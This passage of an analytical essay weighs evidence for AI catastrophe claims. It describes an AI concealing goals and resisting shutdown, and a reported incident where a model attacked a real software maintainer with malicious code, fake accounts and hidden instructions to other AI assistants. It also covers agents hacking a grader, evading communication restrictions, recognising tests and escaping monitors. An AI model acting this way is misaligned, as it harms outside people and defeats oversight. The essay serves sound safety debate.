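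Thorstad is right that the theorems don't establish this. People who expect a catastrophe can reply that he leaves the bank alone because of his other values, and that an AI might lack them. That may be true, but the argument about power then depends on the earlier argument about goals, because an AI that cared enough about people would not disempower them, however useful the power would be.

### Correcting an AI that has gone wrong

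If developers notice that an AI has the wrong goal, they can try to switch it off or retrain it. According to the theory of instrumental convergence, the AI may resist, because either step would stop it from achieving its current goal. If it isn't strong enough to resist, it may do better by hiding the goal until it is. On this argument, an AI has the most reason to look harmless while it is weak, which is also when developers could correct it most easily.

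Other theoretical work suggests that an AI could have a reason to accept correction. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues analyzed a robot that wants what a person wants but is unsure what that is. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that its plan is worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Going ahead is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. Letting the person decide is worth 6 on average if the person stops only bad plans, so the robot does best by not disabling its off switch.

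That result depends on the person judging well and on the robot being unsure of its plan. If the person decides wrongly a fraction e of the time, letting the person decide is worth 6 − 10e, so e must be below 40% for this to be better than going ahead without asking. A robot that is already certain its plan is good gains nothing by asking. A robot that doesn't care what the person wants doesn't have this reason to accept correction, so the method works only if developers have already given the AI roughly the right goal.

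## Whether AI catastrophe arguments resemble the reliable predictions

Warnings of an AI catastrophe claim both that AI systems will pursue goals their developers did not intend and that this will end in catastrophe. The two claims need separate judgments, so the table rates each on the same six features as the historical cases, based on what people knew in early December 2026.

| Feature | AI will pursue unintended goals | This will end in catastrophe |
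|---|---|---|
| Measured inputs | Partly | No |
| Tested mechanism | Partly | No |
| Extrapolation distance | Medium | Long |
| Bounding assumptions | No | No |
| Partial tests | Yes | Partly |
| Independent checking | Partly | No |

On these ratings, the claim about goals has roughly as much support as the CFC warning had in 1974. The claim about catastrophe looks more like the two predictions that failed, Sagan's forecast about the Kuwait fires and the AAA ratings of mortgage securities. That makes it poorly supported, though it could still come true.

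### Measured behavior

The best-documented case of an AI acting against its testers' intentions comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026 it gave AI agents a hacking exercise that involved retrieving protected data from a simulated network. In some runs the agents attacked real people outside the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines the most serious attack, by Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project, created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

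Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The rate in ordinary use is probably much lower, because AISI left internet access on and tested the model without its usual safeguards against hacking. Cyber Daily reported that a setup error also left the exercise with no apparent solution, which pushed the models toward more extreme methods.

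Järviniemi and colleagues then replayed the task in a simulation, starting just before the attack. They edited the model's notes to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. As they added evidence, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. But with all 16 pieces, it still attacked in every sample they observed. When they also added a section that read "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models they tested often attacked in situations where the models said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. But when the investigators asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

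These experiments weaken the reassurance Thorstad drew from his conversation with GPT-4o, because a model can answer a moral question sensibly and then act differently during a long task. Mythos 5 was attempting the exercise AISI had set, though by a method AISI did not want, and the experiments don't show that it had a lasting goal of its own.

Anthropic also searched about 481 million of its own transcripts, mostly from tests and training, for similar cases. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search found four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organizations' systems, and no others as severe. The relevant total is the 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, because a model without access can't break into outside systems. All four incidents came from exercises built by one partner, which had mistakenly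 connected the models to the internet while telling them they were in a simulation.

Nobody has comparable measurements for the later steps toward a catastrophe, such as how often an AI that broke the rules would go on to gain power, or how long it could keep that power once people noticed.

### Tested mechanisms

*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to find out how a test was grading them. The break-in fits the theory that reinforcement learning can produce systems that pursue a high score at the expense of what developers wanted.

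The cause of the Mythos 5 attack is less clear. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its safety training may work less well during long, difficult tasks than when it answers direct questions, but they would need details of that training to find out. They also found what they call motivated reasoning. Mythos 5 often concluded that the maintainer was simulated because the project contained an instruction file for AI assistants, although a human programmer who uses such assistants would have one too. Every clearly invalid argument they identified favored the conclusion that the maintainer wasn't real.

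The mechanism for a catastrophe has had no such test. The theorems on power-seeking can't replace one, and nobody has seen an AI take control of something important and keep it despite people's efforts to take it back.

### Extrapolation and bounds

Extrapolating from Mythos 5 to systems far more capable than people is a much longer step than extrapolating to the next few models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) called most language models at the time "pretty well aligned" but was very worried about future ones.

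Sandberg's rule in *Don't Worry* is not to extend a negative result beyond the conditions that produced it. This explains how someone can reasonably hold both views. AI companies deliberately change the conditions with every new model, and people disagree about whether the results will change smoothly. Sandberg also considers the argument that AI will always make things up. He replies that even if this is true, it doesn't make AI safe, because people make things up too and are sometimes dangerous.

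His rule applies to alarming predictions too. Current models carried out the attacks under particular conditions, so someone who expects much stronger systems to behave worse has to explain why the result should extend to those systems.

A bounding calculation could make up for some of this uncertainty by showing that the risk is high, or near zero, for every plausible set of probabilities, but neither side has one. Setting the three most theoretical of Carlsmith's six probabilities at 80% gave a 25% chance of catastrophe. Setting them at 10% gives 0.05%, about 500 times lower, and a skeptic could choose still lower values.

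Experts' estimates vary just as widely. Those that AI Impacts collected in late 2023 ranged from about 1%, given by two researchers who call themselves optimists, to near certainty, given by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The median AI researcher in one survey gave 5 to 10%. With this kind of disagreement in mind, Kapoor and Narayanan argued in 2024 that such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. Forecasters have no set of similar past events to count and no tested theory to calculate from, so the numbers mostly reflect personal judgment.

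Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are made without past cases or a tested theory. That is a good reason not to base a law on the difference between 5% and 10%, but it doesn't justify treating the probability as zero, which would be an estimate with the same weakness.

### Partial tests

AI researchers can run more partial tests than almost anyone in the historical cases. They can copy a system, return it to an earlier moment, change one fact and run it again, which nobody could do with the monsoon or the mortgage market. For example, AISI built 100 simulated scenarios to see how often eight models would attack people who had nothing to do with the task.

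Some tests have given reassuring results. Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four advanced models as coding assistants in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research.

But even zero attacks in 100 scenarios would be limited evidence. A model that attacks 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of not attacking in any of them, so this result would not rule out a rate of nearly 3%, or almost 30,000 attacks in a million similar situations.

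A more serious problem is that a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Fermi didn't have this problem, because uranium behaves the same whether or not it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their replay experiments because it recognized the simulation too often. Claude Opus 5.5 did much better than earlier Anthropic models, but the researchers think this may be partly because it noticed more often that someone might be testing its alignment.

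Test awareness can also make alarming results look less serious than they are. A model can conclude that real people are not real, as Mythos 5 did, so Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to take bad behavior seriously even when the model has identified the environment as simulated.

Researchers can test some parts of a catastrophe, such as an AI hacking or hiding from a monitor, but they can't safely test whether an AI that could take control of the world would do so.

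### Independent checking

The evidence on unintended goals comes from several organizations and from models made by two companies, so it doesn't depend on one laboratory's mistake. But the checks were not fully independent. AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of the Mythos 5 incident but shared findings while they worked. In Anthropic's large scan, Claude itself reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, which weakens the scan as a test of whether Claude hides things.

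Outside reviewers have had limited access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for the AI risk evaluator METR, only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July 2026. But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and they judged the company's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

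The review is therefore evidence against an immediate catastrophe, but weak evidence about later models, because limited capability stops protecting against catastrophe as models become more capable. It also isn't evidence that the models were misaligned, since a company can fail to prove that its models are aligned even when they are.

Many researchers expect AI to be dangerous, but their agreement is not independent confirmation of the argument for catastrophe. Many of them learned the argument from the same few writers, so an error in the original reasoning could mislead them all.

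### Are the warnings unfalsifiable?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI trained by anything like current methods will develop alien preferences and, once powerful enough, kill everyone as a side effect. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that the book supports this with parables instead of evidence. They complain that Yudkowsky and Soares count bad behavior by AI as confirmation while dismissing good behavior as role-playing, and say the same reasoning would justify suspecting that a coworker who brings cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. They ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about weaker systems, which would not require a hostile superintelligence to exist already.

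Barnett and colleagues have an interest in the answer, since they run a company that critics say will help destroy the world. Their objection is still sound, because a theory that fits both friendly and hostile behavior isn't supported by either. Someone who expects trained systems to resist correction should say in advance which tests would show this, and at what level of capability.

They are less convincing when they say that the recorded bad behavior, such as blackmail and cheating, is human rather than alien. An AI with ordinary human ambition and far more than human ability could still be dangerous.

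They also reject the book's comparison of training with evolution. Evolution can shape a brain only through genes, which hold far less information than a brain learns. Training adjusts every connection in a network directly, so it should give developers much closer control over what the network learns. This is a good reason to expect training to work better than evolution did, but the Mythos 5 experiments show that direct control doesn't guarantee that good answers and good actions go together.

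El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, made the broadest claim from the record. He wrote in November 2025 that, sixty years after Good proposed the intelligence explosion, nobody had observed any of the three things a catastrophe would require. The events of 2026 affect each differently:

- **Sustained self-improvement.** Nobody has reported AI improving itself without limit. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research by mid-July.
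- **Autonomous strategic awareness.** Kapoor and Narayanan report that OpenAI agents used an old wiki to communicate with each other despite restrictions. That falls well short of a plan to take power, but it is no longer true that nothing of the kind has happened.
- **Intractable lethal misalignment.** Nobody has observed this, and nobody could have observed it in time to be warned, because by definition it kills people and can't be fixed.

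El Louadi also pointed out that performance improves smoothly as companies add computing power. But a smooth curve can cross a threshold, as the multiplication factor in Chicago did when Fermi's team added the last layers. He also cited annual gains on a popular knowledge test, which fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. Scores can't exceed 100, so gains have to shrink as models approach that limit.

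### The first critical attempt

Yudkowsky and Soares think the main difficulty is a gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist changes to its goals, and "after", when it could do both. Engineers can test their methods only before the gap, but the methods have to work after it "on the first try".

Barnett and colleagues answer that no sharp gap exists. They argue that AI systems will pass through a middle stage, when people can find and fix problems, in which the systems, like Microsoft, can resist some attempts to control them but can't take over the world. They say language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong and corrected it.

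Yudkowsky and Soares are right that there would be a first system whose failure people couldn't undo. The difficulty of getting that system right depends on how much it differs from the last one people could correct. Engineers would have to extrapolate only a little if it were slightly more capable, as Fermi did with the final layers of his reactor, but much further if AI research sped up so much that capability doubled several times between tests.

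An AI's capability may also matter less than its ability to conceal misbehavior. Kapoor and Narayanan think the recent incidents support the view that people can learn about the dangers gradually, because agents broke rules in plain view while they were still bad at hiding their traces and far from able to do serious harm. But Järviniemi and colleagues point to a separate incident Anthropic analyzed, in which the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behavior because the model's invalid reasoning would have made its actions seem justified. If developers train away only the misbehavior they can see, each new version may seem safer than it is.

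Learning from mistakes also requires companies to act on them. Kapoor and Narayanan say known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, and they admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

Yudkowsky and Soares use Fermi's nuclear pile to argue that ignorance is dangerous. In *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* they say the pile was safe because Fermi understood it, not because anyone had followed safety rules, and that nobody can model AI even a fraction as well. They imagine a critic who sees no need to worry until scientists agree on where the danger begins. They reply that if scientists expect an explosion but can't say when, people should worry more.

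That answer is convincing only if there is already good evidence of a threshold. In their story, the bricks grow warmer when people bring them together, which suggests a process that feeds itself. Not knowing whether a threshold exists is a weaker reason for alarm, because people could say the same of almost any new technology.

Fermi also gained much of his understanding from his small test piles. This supports the skeptics' view that people learn by building, as long as the systems they learn from are too weak to do great harm. But Fermi could measure how close each pile was to a self-sustaining reaction. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report good results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models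 to pass them.

### Is AI too different for precedents to matter?

When skeptics point out that earlier technologies became safe through trial and error, people who fear a catastrophe often answer that AI is different. Some skeptics object that this answer can be used to dismiss any precedent, because if a sufficiently intelligent system could get around every obstacle, no past case could count as evidence against the warning.

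The objection is right about unspecified differences, but some differences are specific and observable. For example, an AI may recognize that it is being tested, which changes what a good result means. Mueller pointed to a difference of this kind when he objected to flying the Saturn V with dummy stages. By contrast, someone who says that a superintelligence would find a way around any defense has not named a particular step that has changed.

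Skeptics have to meet the same standard when they choose precedents. Cars and planes became safer because engineers studied thousands of fatal accidents. That history is a good precedent for AI only if AI accidents also stay small enough for people to learn from them.

### Who has to prove what

Skeptics usually say that anyone predicting a disaster should prove it, because people can imagine endless disasters and delay has downsides. Yudkowsky and Soares want people to work out the science before going further, which puts the burden of proof on AI developers. Neither side can currently prove its case, so the side with the burden of proof loses the argument.

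Weak theory undermines reassurances as much as warnings when both depend on it. The argument for safety in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has eight main claims, including that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities and that the company has considered enough kinds of threat. The argument relies partly on experience with earlier models, and the report lists sudden change with scale among its limitations. Hundreds of millions of people have used AI without a catastrophe, which favors the skeptics, but the systems they used probably couldn't have caused one.

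The size of the possible loss is a reason to ask more of the people building AI. Even with Carlsmith's three most disputed probabilities set at 10%, the risk is about 160 times the limit of three in a million that Buck attributed to Compton. AI Impacts found few attempts to set such a limit for AI. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested he might accept a risk as high as 2%, or 160 million expected deaths, if the reward were answers to humanity's greatest questions. Adrian Kent, who criticized the collider safety studies, wanted experts with no stake in an experiment to agree on acceptable risk limits well in advance.

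Requiring companies to prove that an AI is safe before they build it would amount to a ban for now, because no accepted method of proof exists. Some people want that, but they need to defend it as a ban, including its drawbacks. A lighter rule would require companies to produce evidence and let others examine it. Casper and colleagues favor rules of this kind because waiting for strong evidence can mean waiting until the harm is done, and nobody will find evidence without looking for it. Cotra argues that companies' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to verify, so outside investigators should focus on generating and publishing evidence.

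It is reasonable to put the burden on the companies, because they hold the models and the records. They also have commercial reasons to keep both secret. METR was able to publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.
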